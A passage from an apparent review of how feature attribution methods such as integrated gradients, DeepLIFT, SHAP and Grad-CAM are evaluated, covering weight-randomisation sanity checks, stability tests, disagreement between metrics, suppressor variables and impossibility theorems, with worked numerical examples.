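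This is weak evidence that integrated gradients is unfaithful, and DeepLIFT was not among the methods tested. Mills and colleagues argue that a fully faithful and complete explanation would make new behaviour predictable. But an attribution covers one input relative to one reference, and a list of 25 words leaves out the size and sign of each score. The linear formula was easier to explain because its weights apply to every question.

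*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses a test closer to what an attribution describes. The judge receives an input, the model's output and an explanation, and predicts the output for an altered version of the input. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* replaces the general-purpose judge with a network of the same design as the original model, trained to copy its predictions from inputs with the top-ranked words added. This network might learn to use patterns in the highlighted words that mean nothing to a person.

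Model judges can also succeed without using the explanations. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the answers of text classifiers. The classifiers had labelled half of the examples correctly, so a judge that always gave the correct label would score 0.5. Yet judges given only the task description and the class names scored above 0.7 on several datasets, so they reproduced at least 40% of the classifiers' mistakes. LIME's word scores improved one judge's predictions by a small but statistically significant amount.

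Hiding the class names behind labels such as "Class 1" created a different shortcut. Poché and colleagues added a dummy explanation that only named the predicted class, which revealed to the judge what each label stood for. It beat every concept-based method they compared it with, although it contained nothing about how the classifier worked. They recommend including a dummy explanation in every such test, using several judges, and choosing more examples that the classifier gets wrong.

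## Checks that need no ground truth, and whether the scores agree

Most people who use attribution have an ordinary trained model, with no planted signal, removable parts or known motifs to compare the scores with. They can still check some properties that a correct attribution should have. For example, the scores should change when the model changes, and stay much the same when the input changes in a way that hardly affects the model's output.

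### Scrambling the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a test that destroys what a network has learned and checks whether its attributions change:

1. Compute the attribution for the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the last layer with random numbers and compute the attribution again.
3. Continue towards the input, one block of layers at a time, until the whole network is random.
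4. Measure how similar each new attribution is to the original.

The similarity should fall. An edge detector would fail the test completely, because it draws the outlines in a picture without using the network. Adebayo and colleagues point out that its output looks strikingly like the maps from some attribution methods.

A companion test trains a network on shuffled labels. Large networks can memorise these labels, and Adebayo and colleagues trained their networks to over 95% accuracy on the training images, although the networks did no better than chance on new images. If an attribution looks the same for such a network as for one trained on the correct labels, it does not explain how images relate to labels.

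The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. The maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed, even when the whole network was random. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. A bug in the code caused part of this result. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) found that the bug had kept the maps identical when the early layers were randomised, but confirmed that guided backpropagation ignores the last layer.

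For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on the signs of the scores. The rank correlation with the original scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, but it stayed high when Adebayo and colleagues compared absolute values. The outline of a bird was also still visible in the maps. Both methods multiply by the input, which doesn't change when the weights are randomised. For example, the linear model from the first section, with weights $(3, -2, 0.5)$ and input $(2, 1, 4)$, has the attribution $(6, -2, 2)$. With new random weights of $(1, 2, -1)$, the attribution becomes $(2, 2, -4)$. The cosine similarity between the two attributions is 0, or 0.74 if the signs are dropped.

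DeepLIFT also multiplies by the difference from the reference. With a black reference, the background of a handwritten digit scores zero whatever the weights are, so the digit's shape will show up even for a random network. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) later found that DeepLIFT and its SHAP version did respond to randomised weights.

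### Why some methods ignore the later layers

Sixt and colleagues tested a range of methods that, like guided backpropagation, replace the gradient with their own rules for passing credit backwards. All of them except DeepLIFT also failed. The most common cause was a rule that passes back only positive contributions, which one version of LRP and several related methods use.

Under such a rule, each layer shares out credit using a matrix with no negative entries. Suppose every layer has two neurons and uses the matrix

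$$Z = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.3 \\ 0.3 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If the credit for "cat" starts on one neuron, as $(1, 0)$, and the credit for "dog" on the other, as $(0, 1)$, one layer down they are $(0.7, 0.3)$ and $(0.3, 0.7)$. After five layers they are about $(0.505, 0.495)$ and $(0.495, 0.505)$. The two classes now have almost the same attribution, and the last layer, which distinguishes cats from dogs, has almost no influence on it. Sixt and colleagues prove that under mild conditions a long product of such matrices approaches one that maps every starting vector to the same direction. In a real network, that direction depends on the image and the early layers, so the map can still look like a sensible outline of the object.

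Negative entries can prevent this. The matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

keeps the two starting vectors at right angles through any number of layers. DeepLIFT tracks positive and negative credit separately, but a negative weight turns one into the other at the next layer. When Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing, DeepLIFT's scores converged too.

The first test measured the effect on two standard image networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and on a smaller one. It passed two random vectors back from the final layer with the same rule and computed the cosine similarity between the results. For most rules the results converged, with a similarity of at least 0.99, but they did not for DeepLIFT or the basic rule of LRP, which equals gradient times input in these networks. A second test compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class. The structural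 similarity was close to 1 for the converging methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others.

This is good evidence that DeepLIFT's scores reflect the whole network. It doesn't show that they divide the credit correctly. Gradient times input also avoids convergence, despite its known problems at thresholds.

### How the result depends on the task and the comparison

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that a good method can fail the randomisation check because of the images used to test it. In a picture of a digit on a black background, the digit is the only thing to highlight, so a random network's map and a correct map for the trained network may both highlight it.

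They therefore designed tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, they added a rectangle or an empty circle to some digits and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. In another, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the object from the first of two groups determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object in both tasks, and its maps clearly differed from those for a random network. They judged example maps by eye, so their evidence doesn't show how often this happens.

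Yona and Greenfeld's result is compatible with that of Sixt and colleagues. Yona and Greenfeld trained a separate network for each digit task, so the early layers could have learned to respond to different objects. Guided backpropagation reflects the early layers, so it can pass their test while ignoring the last layer. Comparing the maps for two classes in the same network, as Sixt and colleagues did, is a stricter check.

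Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raise two further objections. One concerns the structural similarity index (SSIM), a common way of comparing the maps. For two matching patches $P$ and $Q$, it multiplies a measure of how close their average scores are by a measure of how closely their patterns match:

$$\frac{c + 2\,\text{cov}(P, Q)}{c + \text{var}(P) + \text{var}(Q)},$$

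where $c$ is a small constant. If a method returns random noise, the covariance is about zero, this fraction is tiny, and the method gets a nearly perfect score. The test therefore rewards noisy methods, and gradients in deep networks are noisy.

The other objection is that randomising the top layers leaves much of the network intact. If the early layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them can't either, so a correct attribution should give it no importance before or after randomisation. Strong signals also tend to stay strong. Binder and colleagues prove that if one group of neurons is at least ten times as active as another of the same size, random weights give the weaker group the larger positive contribution at most about 3% of the time. Some networks have skip connections, which carry signals around a layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of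 such a network, its scores for 1,000 classes remained correlated with the original scores, so a faithful attribution should have stayed similar.

They conclude that the check can show whether randomisation affects an attribution at all, but shouldn't be used to rank the methods that pass. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two revised versions to address the measurement problem. Smooth MPRT reduces the effect of noise by averaging over samples. Efficient MPRT drops the similarity measure and checks how much more complex the attribution becomes once the whole network is random. The results of both versions still depend on the task.

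Researchers still use the original check, and its result can still depend on the measure. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tests a medical image classifier that produces its own attribution map. After full randomisation, the cosine similarity between the old and new maps was 0.963, a clear failure by that measure, but the overlap between their top 10% of patches was 0.109, almost exactly what chance would give. The cosine stays high however the patches are ranked, because all the scores in these maps are positive and vary smoothly.

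In *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop disease detection, randomizing only the classifier layer reduced the correlation between Grad-CAM's new and original maps to 0.39. SmoothGrad's correlation was still 0.75, and it fell below 0.33 only when earlier blocks were also randomized. *FedXCrop* counts SmoothGrad's result as a partial failure. Based on Binder and colleagues' arguments, the result may be less serious, because the blocks that were still trained may have kept responding to the same parts of the leaf.

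### Stable attributions can still be wrong

Stability tests change the input slightly and measure how much the attribution $a(x)$ changes. A common version looks for the worst case among small changes $\delta$:

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \frac{\|a(x + \delta) - a(x)\|}{\|\delta\|}.$$

A low value means that no small change to the input changes the scores much. But a method that gives every pixel the same score on every image gets a perfect 0. A correct attribution may also be unstable because the model itself is unstable. For example, the slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at its threshold, so a gradient that jumps there is accurate.

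Small changes can also alter the prediction, and then the attribution should change too. *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar, 2026) therefore counts only cases where the network's top class stays the same. It rotates, shifts, brightens, compresses or adds noise to about 70,000 images and compares the attributions before and after. Its overall score averages SSIM, a rank score and the overlap between the 100 highest-scoring values. The table shows the results on ImageNet, with higher scores being better. GradientSHAP is a gradient-based version of SHAP.

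| Method | SSIM | Rank score | Overlap of top 100 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.885 | 0.966 | 0.314 | 0.722 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.706 | 0.603 | 0.060 | 0.457 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.681 | 0.570 | 0.037 | 0.429 |
| LIME | 0.342 | 0.582 | 0.072 | 0.332 |

Unrelated rankings get a rank score of 0.5, so the 0.603 for integrated gradients corresponds to a Spearman correlation of only about 0.21.

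Grad-CAM leads partly because its maps are coarse. In some of these networks it scores a 7-by-7 grid of regions and enlarges the result, which smooths over small differences. The benchmark also appears to compare the maps for an image and its rotated copy pixel by pixel, without rotating the second map back. An attribution that correctly followed a bird's head to its new position would then lose more points than a blurry one.

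The filter removed many cases. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar report that fewer than 1% of the images from CIFAR-10 and COCO, another photograph collection, kept their class after being shifted, brightened or compressed, perhaps because the networks were not trained on those datasets. Their survival figures for ImageNet are inconsistent, since they give an average of 63.3%, but the highest rates they list for the five changes average only about 41%.

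Keeping the same class is a loose requirement, since the network's confidence can still change a lot. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, look at the logit instead. For each image $x$, they train a small generator to produce similar images $\tilde{x}$ that keep the class and satisfy

$$|F(x) - F(\tilde{x})| \le \delta,$$

and measure the average distance between the attributions. They tested DeepLIFT and seven other methods on well-trained and badly trained networks. An older stability measure ranked the methods differently for the two kinds of network. On one dataset, for example, integrated gradients moved from last place for the good network to fourth for the bad one. The new measure gave the same order for both, which suggests that it depends less on the quality of the network.

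However, they set $\delta$ to 5 in their examples. If the other logits stay the same, a fall of 5 in the class's logit cuts the odds of that class by a factor of almost 150. Completeness would then require the sum of DeepLIFT's scores to fall by 5 as well, assuming the same reference, so some of the change that the test penalises is correct. Halving all of a method's scores would also halve the distance.

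Stability was a poor guide to fidelity in these experiments. Kiourti and colleagues measured fidelity by setting groups of pixels to a neutral value and comparing the change in the output with the sum of those pixels' scores. SmoothGrad was the second most stable method but had the lowest fidelity. Integrated gradients and gradient times input were less stable but had higher fidelity. The fidelity test does put SmoothGrad at a disadvantage, because it averages slopes, which aren't meant to add up to a change in the output.

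### When methods disagree about the same prediction

Attribution methods often explain the same prediction differently, which Krishna and colleagues named the "disagreement problem". Sarpong and Commey report that Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found a median Spearman correlation below 0.5 between methods. The methods also disagreed on the DNA models discussed in an earlier section.

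A low correlation doesn't prove that any method is wrong. The gradient and integrated gradients measure different things, and in the earlier investment example, the investment with the larger slope made the smaller contribution. Disagreement is more worrying when two methods are meant to measure the same thing with the same reference. Agreement is also only weak evidence that the scores are right, because related formulas can share an error. For example, DeepLIFT with Rescale and integrated gradients both give all the credit for a minimum to the smaller input.

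### When metrics disagree about the methods

A metric that reliably measured accuracy could settle these disagreements, but researchers have many metrics to choose from. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues cite a review by Dembinsky and colleagues that counted more than 400, in 41 families and five broad categories. The review calls fidelity, another word for faithfulness, the foundation of the evaluation process, but researchers seem not to have agreed on how to measure it, given how many metrics there are.

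Researchers compare two metrics by scoring the same attributions with both and computing the correlation between the scores, which should be high if both metrics measure accuracy. Tomsett and colleagues did this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* and found that metrics designed to measure accuracy seemed to measure different properties. Gevaert and colleagues extended the comparison to 14 metrics and eight datasets and came to the same conclusion. The results, including those of the randomisation check, also varied a lot between datasets. DeepSHAP did not always do better than DeepLIFT, although it has stronger theoretical support and takes more computation. Gevaert and colleagues recommend running the metrics again for each new application instead of relying on published rankings.

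Binder and colleagues found that guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did worse than the plain gradient on the randomisation check but much better on a deletion test that replaced patches of the image with blurred ones. This may be because the two tests have opposite biases, since the randomisation check rewards noise and deletion tests can reward smooth maps. ROAR, the deletion test that retrains the network, gave guided backpropagation and integrated gradients similarly poor scores. As Sixt and colleagues point out, it therefore can't distinguish methods that ignore the later layers from those that don't.

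Metrics sometimes agree. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (Kavak and Wachinger, 2026) compares 15 methods on nine metrics, using three image datasets and two networks. The paper's own version of integrated gradients, which averages over references made of random noise, came first on seven metrics and second on the other two. That is more convincing than a win on one metric, but two of the tests, deletion and insertion, both replace pixels and may share a bias.

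Metrics also become less informative when people design methods to do well on them. Kavak and Wachinger describe a rival method, DiffIG, that chooses its path from the reference to the image using a reward trained on the metric that later evaluates it. However, the DiffIG paper's own experiments suggest that the reward contributes little, since the method kept 96% to 99% of its best score without it.

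### Testing a metric on a known answer

Correlations between metrics can't show which metric is right. A more direct test is to choose a model whose correct attribution is known and check whether each metric ranks that attribution above some bad ones.

For the linear model $F = 3x_1 - 2x_2 + 0.5x_3 + 1$ at the input $(2, 1, 4)$, with a reference of zeros, the correct attribution is $(6, -2, 2)$. The table compares it with three attributions that don't use the model, which are a copy of the input, a constant, and fresh random numbers each time. The deletion test sets features to zero in order of their scores and averages the model's outputs. The stability test raises $x_1$ by 0.1 and measures how much the attribution changes. The randomisation check changes the weights to $(1, 2, -1)$ and measures the cosine similarity between the new and original attributions. Lower is better in every column.

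| Attribution | Deletion | Stability | Randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: (6, −2, 2) | 0.33 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Copy of the input: (2, 1, 4) | 1.67 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Constant: (1, 1, 1) | 3 on average | 0 | 1 |
| Random numbers | 3 on average | Usually large | 0 on average |

Only the deletion test ranks the correct attribution first. The stability test ranks it third, behind two attributions that ignore the model. The randomisation check rejects those two but can't distinguish the correct attribution from random numbers. A user could still combine the tests, because each bad attribution fails at least one of them.

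This is an easy case for deletion, because the features don't interact and the fill-in value matches the reference. Deletion did much worse on the colour-counting network from an earlier section, where its ranking of the methods agreed only moderately with the correct one.

The objections to the randomisation check came from experiments where the answer was known in advance. Binder and colleagues tested the check on random noise, which is useless as an explanation, and the noise scored almost perfectly. Yona and Greenfeld used tasks with a known answer to show that a method the check had rejected could find the right object.

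Other researchers have tested metrics more systematically. *MetaQuantus*, a 2023 framework by Hedström and colleagues, makes small changes that should leave a metric's scores unchanged and disruptive changes that should alter them. This doesn't require a known answer, but a metric could pass both tests and still measure the wrong thing. A 2025 study by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues tested metrics on decision trees, whose branches show which features led to a prediction. In their 2026 paper, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues cite four such evaluations and say all of them found that many widely used metrics are unreliable and inconsistent across experiments. They attribute this to the lack of an outside standard and compare the problem to judging how well a program has grouped data when nobody knows the right groups.

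## Whether a true attribution exists at all

Attribution scores can be checked against a ground truth only if a correct attribution exists, and researchers disagree about whether one does. Some hold that each method measures something different, so no single set of scores is the true one. Others define the true attribution by the data and count a feature as important only if it is related to the label. Still others define it as how the model's output changes when someone alters the input in a specified way.

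### Every method answers its own question

Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which of two conflicting attributions is correct usually makes no sense. Their example is the function $x_1 x_2$ at the input (1, 1), where the output is 1. With a reference of (0, 0), integrated gradients and the Shapley value both give each input one half. With a reference of (1, 0), only $x_2$ has changed, so the scores are (0, 1). In both cases the output rises by 1 and the scores sum to 1, so both attributions satisfy completeness, but they explain different changes in the input.

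Sarpong and Commey conclude that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share a reference, a path and a way of removing features. This is mostly right, but some scores, such as a nonzero score for an input with no connection to the output, are wrong whichever reference, path and removal method the user chooses.

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, give this view a mathematical form. They show that eight attribution methods all fit a linear model to the network's behaviour around one input. The methods differ in how they measure the fit and in which altered inputs they use, called the neighbourhood:

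- The gradient uses tiny random changes to the features, while SmoothGrad and a variant of LIME use larger ones.
- Integrated gradients scales the whole input between zero and its actual value, and gradient times input uses only scalings close to the actual value.
- Occlusion, LIME and Kernel SHAP switch features off.

Their "no free lunch" theorem is that no fitted model $g$ can be accurate in every neighbourhood. Let $d$ be the smallest worst-case error that any linear model can achieve over all possible inputs. However well $g$ fits one neighbourhood, its worst error in some other neighbourhood is at least $d$.

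For example, if $F = \max(0, x - 1)$ for inputs between 0 and 3, the line $x - 1$ fits $F$ exactly near $x = 2$, but at $x = 0$ it gives −1 instead of 0, an error of 1. The best single line for the whole range, $\tfrac{2}{3}x - \tfrac{1}{3}$, has a maximum error of 1/3, so $d = 1/3$.

The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. Han and colleagues prove it by finding the input where $g$ fits worst and choosing a neighbourhood that includes it, but nobody may ever want an explanation for that neighbourhood. Also, if the network is linear, $d$ is zero and one explanation can be right everywhere.

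Their experiments are better evidence that the choice matters in practice. In one, they trained a network to predict life expectancy from data on countries, altered the features that each method ranked lowest, and measured how much the prediction changed. When they set those features to zero, the prediction changed least for integrated gradients, gradient times input, occlusion, LIME and Kernel SHAP. When they added random noise instead, it changed least for the gradient and SmoothGrad. The tabular benchmark favoured gradients for a similar reason, since it defined importance by the effect of a very small step.

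A particular question can still have a true answer. Han and colleagues say that once the user specifies a neighbourhood, the best explanation is the one that fits it. A benchmark can then check whether a method finds that explanation, as long as its designers say which neighbourhood they chose.

They also propose choosing between methods by checking whether their explanation of a linear model recovers the model's weights. For the linear model in the first section, the gradient passes with $(3, -2, 0.5)$, while methods that give the contributions $(6, -2, 2)$ fail. But the earlier investment example showed that people sometimes want contributions rather than slopes. The rule therefore favours asking about slopes without showing that asking about contributions is mistaken.

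Han and colleagues exclude DeepLIFT from the eight methods because it lacks implementation invariance, so its scores can't come from fitting the function. Its defenders therefore have to say that the scores describe the network's internal steps, not how outputs depend on inputs.

### A feature the model needs but the label ignores

Clark and colleagues looked to the data for the truth in their benchmark of shapes on noisy backgrounds. They count a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the label, or if the experimenters tied it to the label when they built the data. Suppressor variables are the hardest case for this standard. Suppose $z$ is the quantity to predict, $d$ is an unrelated disturbance, and the model receives two features:

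$$x_1 = z + d, \qquad x_2 = d.$$

The model $F = x_1 - x_2$ predicts $z$ perfectly. If $z$ and $d$ are independent, with variances of 1 and 9, $x_1$ alone can explain only 10% of the variation in $z$, because $z$ is mixed with the disturbance $d$ in $x_1$. $x_2$ alone explains none of it. Clark and colleagues give a realistic example in which part of a photograph's background shows the general lighting. The background is unrelated to the object's class, but a network can use it to correct the object's brightness.

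When $z = 1$ and $d = 3$, the input is (4, 3) and the output is 1. With a reference of zeros, DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and the Shapley value all give the scores (4, −3). The score for $x_2$ is always $-d$, so its size depends only on the size of the disturbance. Clark and colleagues cite a 2023 proof by Wilming and colleagues that many popular methods can give a suppressor arbitrarily high importance, even in a linear model with two features.

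Clark, Wilming and Haufe consider this undesirable because it can mislead people. If the features were medical measurements and $z$ were the severity of a disease, a large score for $x_2$ might lead a doctor to look for a link between $x_2$ and the disease, although none exists. In 2014, Haufe and colleagues proposed an alternative called activation patterns, which measure how each feature varies with the model's prediction. Here the prediction equals $z$. On average, $x_1$ rises by 1 when the prediction rises by 1, and $x_2$ doesn't change, so the pattern is (1, 0). Methods based on these patterns did best in a 2022 benchmark by Wilming and colleagues, but that benchmark also defined importance by statistical dependence on the label, which gave these methods an advantage.

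The reply is that the model does use $x_2$, because raising $x_2$ by 1 while $x_1$ stays the same always lowers the output by 1. If the instrument that measures $x_2$ broke and reported 0, the output in the example would jump from 1 to 4. Someone relying on an attribution of zero would not expect this change.

Sarpong and Commey describe a dispute over Shapley values based on conditional averages. Janzing and colleagues reject conditional averages because using them confuses association with causation. Aas and colleagues prefer them for managing financial and other risks, because filling in features independently can create combinations that never occur and give correlated features implausibly large scores. For example, two correlated features might score 4 and −3 when the output is 1.

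But conditional averages still give $x_2$ credit. If $z$ and $d$ are normally distributed with mean zero, the average prediction is 0.4 given only $x_1 = 4$, 0 given only $x_2 = 3$, and 1 given both. Averaging each feature's contribution over the two orders in which they can be added gives $x_1$ a score of 0.7 and $x_2$ a score of 0.3, because $x_2$ becomes informative once $x_1$ is known.

| Standard | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
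|---|---|---|
| Contribution relative to a reference of zeros | 4 | −3 |
| Shapley value with conditional averages | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Activation pattern | 1 | 0 |

A standard based on association also has trouble with features that work only in combination. In Clark and colleagues' matching-signs task, each shape alone gives no information about the class, just as $x_2$ alone gives no information about $z$. They still count both shapes as important, because they used the shapes to define the classes. The shapes therefore differ from a suppressor in how the experimenters made the data, which people rarely know for real data.

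If attribution is meant to explain a model, crediting $x_2$ is correct. Someone who wants to know whether $x_2$ is related to the disease can measure their correlation without a network. The warning still matters, because researchers often use attributions to learn about the world, as the genomics studies did.

### Two models with the same score

If the ground truth is how the model responds to changes in its input, anyone who can run the model can measure it. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that a large group of attribution methods may not reveal this behaviour.

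They treat the problem as a hypothesis test. A user has the scores for one input and wants to know what happens when one feature changes by up to $\delta$. One hypothesis might be that the output rises with the feature, and the other that it falls. The user applies some decision rule to the scores. The rule's specificity is its chance of being right when the first hypothesis is true, and its sensitivity is its chance of being right when the second is true. Both refer to the worst case over all the models that fit the hypothesis. A perfect rule scores 1 on each, and a coin flip scores 0.5 on each. The theorem says that for every decision rule,

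$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1,$$

so no rule can guarantee better results than guessing. It has three main conditions:

- The attribution method is complete and linear. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, $f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots$, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.
- The reference, or at least some of the references, lies outside the range of changes the user is asking about.
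- The possible models include functions made of straight pieces outside that range. ReLU networks can represent such functions.

Three functions of a single feature show why this happens. The reference is 0 and the input is 2.

| Function | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Attribution | Slope at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A = \max(0, x - 1)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $B = x - 2\max(0, x - 1.5)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
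| $C = x - 1$ | −1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

With only one feature, completeness forces the attribution to equal the output at the input minus the output at the reference. $A$ and $B$ therefore get the same score, although raising $x$ above 2 raises $A$ and lowers $B$, so a rule that uses only the score must give the same answer for both. $A$ and $C$ are identical for every $x$ above 1 but get different scores, because the score depends on the output at a distant reference. The slope of a network's output can change anywhere between the reference and the input without affecting how the network behaves near the input.

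The gradient distinguishes $A$ from $B$. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the gradient can detect whether a model is sensitive to small enough changes in a feature. How small the changes must be depends on how sharply the model's output curves.

The theorem takes the model's behaviour near the input as the truth and shows that scores from methods that meet its two requirements, such as SHAP and integrated gradients, can fail to reveal it. It does not show that there is no truth to find. Sarpong and Commey describe it as proof that no method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once, but SHAP and integrated gradients meet both of the theorem's requirements.

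Errors can also be common across randomly drawn functions. Bilodeau and colleagues consider curves such as $F = ax^2 - x$ at $x = 1$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. If the references average 0 and their squares average 0.5, the attribution is $0.5a - 1$ and the slope is $2a - 1$. These have opposite signs when $a$ is between 0.5 and 2, which happens about 29% of the time.

### Does the theorem apply to DeepLIFT?

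Bilodeau and colleagues prove that SHAP and integrated gradients meet the linearity condition. DeepLIFT is complete but doesn't always meet it, because the condition concerns the function that a network computes, while DeepLIFT's scores depend on how the network computes it. In an earlier example, DeepLIFT gave two inputs scores of −1/6 and 1/6 although the network's output was always zero. Zero is the sum of two functions that are each zero, so a complete and linear method must give both inputs a score of zero. (The earlier table lists DeepLIFT as linear because it refers to adding the outputs of whole networks without changing their internal structure.)

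The theorem as stated therefore doesn't cover DeepLIFT, but its conclusion still holds there. This is an inference from the proof, not a result Bilodeau and colleagues report. For a question about one feature, the proof needs only models that use that feature and ignore the rest. In a network where the other inputs have no connections, DeepLIFT gives those inputs scores of zero, so completeness requires the remaining feature's score to equal the whole output difference. DeepLIFT therefore gives $A$ and $B$ the same score, with either Rescale or RevealCancel.

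### The experiments on eight datasets

Trained networks might behave better than the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They used five datasets in table form (on wine, credit approval, chess, proteins and the age of shellfish) and three image collections (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). For each dataset, they trained ten networks and computed attributions for 20 test examples. They then used the scores to answer two questions about each feature:

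- **Recourse:** would raising the feature give a higher output than lowering it?
- **Sensitivity:** does changing the feature move the output more than 80% of similar changes do?

They found the true answers by changing the feature by up to 10% of its range and running the network. For recourse, they predicted a rise whenever the score exceeded a threshold, and tried 40 thresholds. For sensitivity, they did the same with the absolute value of the score.

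SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and a version of LIME did much better on some of the tables, but every method was close to chance on images. The image test is less relevant to how people use attributions, because it covered changes to single pixels and people usually look at regions.

Integrated gradients generally did worse with a reference of all zeros, which was the average of the data, than with each feature's minimum. The way the experimenters read the scores may explain part of this. Suppose a linear model gives a feature a weight of 3, and the feature is 1 below its average. With the average as the reference, the score is −3, although raising the feature would raise the output. With the minimum as the reference, the feature is never below the reference, so the score never has the opposite sign from the weight. DeepLIFT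 scores would have the same problem, but a user could avoid it here by looking at the multiplier, which is 3 with either reference. The multiplier doesn't help in the worst case, since it is 0.5 for both $A$ and $B$.

### Recourse and stability can conflict

People who want to change a decision need an attribution that points to a change that would work. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2023) proves that, in general, no method can always do this and also be robust. A method is robust if small changes in the input never cause large changes in the scores.

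An attribution score can't always be both robust and useful as advice on what to change. Suppose a system accepts anyone whose value is at least 1 or at most −1, and people can change their value by at most 1. Someone at 0.1 has to go up to be accepted, so their score should be positive, and someone at −0.1 has to go down, so theirs should be negative. A score that changes smoothly between them must be zero somewhere, and a person at that point would be advised not to change. A score that jumps from positive to negative is useful as advice but isn't robust.

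Fokkema and colleagues give counterexamples for LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. The theorem also means that a stability test can penalise a method for giving correct advice. They suggest allowing a method to return several attributions for one input. In the example, someone at exactly 0 could then learn that moving either up or down by 1 would work.

### How much the theorems depend on rich models

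A common reply is that these theorems allow for models far stranger than the ones people use. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) examines how much this matters. In its setup, a user knows the class of models and sees one prediction and its explanation. The explanation is informative if it can rule out some pattern of predictions on other data that the prediction alone would have allowed.

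Unless a model's complexity is limited, many common explanations of its output on one input guarantee nothing about its behavior on others. A gradient has this problem if the model could be any differentiable function, even one with limited steepness, because the slope might change immediately. SHAP values are also uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, and for sums of one such tree per feature, even though SHAP recovers each feature's contribution exactly for these sums. An attribution can therefore be correct for one input without guaranteeing anything about any other. Collecting any finite number of explanations doesn't solve this problem.

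Limits on complexity change the result. SHAP becomes informative for trees of limited depth, and gradients become informative if there is also a limit on how fast the slope can change. For example, if the slope is 2 at the input and can't change by more than 4 per unit, it stays positive for at least 0.5 in each direction, so the user knows that the output rises over that whole range.

This supports the reply only in part. People who use a trained network rarely know such a limit, and a ReLU network breaks the condition on slopes wherever a unit switches on or off. Günther and colleagues, however, ask what a user can conclude with certainty. An explanation that fails their test might still give a user reason to think some behaviour much more likely, a possibility they leave to future work. Their results cover tabular data, and they accept that uninformative explanations can still be useful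 for exploring data or finding bugs.

### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that users should define their question precisely, then answer it by running the model on altered inputs. For example, suppose the output can't change faster than the feature does, and the user wants to know whether raising the feature by up to 5% can increase the output by at least 1%. If it can, the output must be above its starting value over at least a fifth of that range, so testing eleven random values in the range has a better than 90% chance of finding an increase, and any increase found this way is real.

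The number of queries needed grows very quickly when features change together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that the same check on ten features at once takes roughly 20,000 queries, assuming the increase isn't confined to a corner of the range. If it is, finding it with the same confidence would take more than 20 million. Checking the ten features separately would take only 110 queries but would miss effects that appear only in combination, such as the one in the saturated network.

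Answering some questions also requires dividing a total, for example to say how much of a high predicted risk is due to the patient's age. Querying the model can measure its output for any combination of features, but those measurements don't determine how to divide an effect that two features produce together. That requires a rule such as the Shapley value. Where reasonable rules differ, no further fact about the model makes one of them true.

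For questions that queries can answer, attribution's main advantage is speed, and the scores can suggest which features to test directly.

Casper, who led the trojan comparison, doubted that even this was worth much. He thought that attribution could show only which features of particular inputs a model responds to, and that people could learn the same thing by running the model on a set of test cases and seeing what those with a given result have in common. He knew of no study comparing the two approaches. He allowed one exception, in which scores for individual words helped people find inputs that fooled a language classifier, though this took a great deal of human work.

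The watermarked horse photographs are some evidence against his view, since nobody had noticed the watermarks until attributions highlighted them. But one success doesn't show how often attributions would reveal more than a careful look at the same photographs, especially since attributions can also highlight watermarks that a network barely uses. A fair test would give two groups of people the same model and amount of time, show attributions to only one group, and count the real faults each group found.
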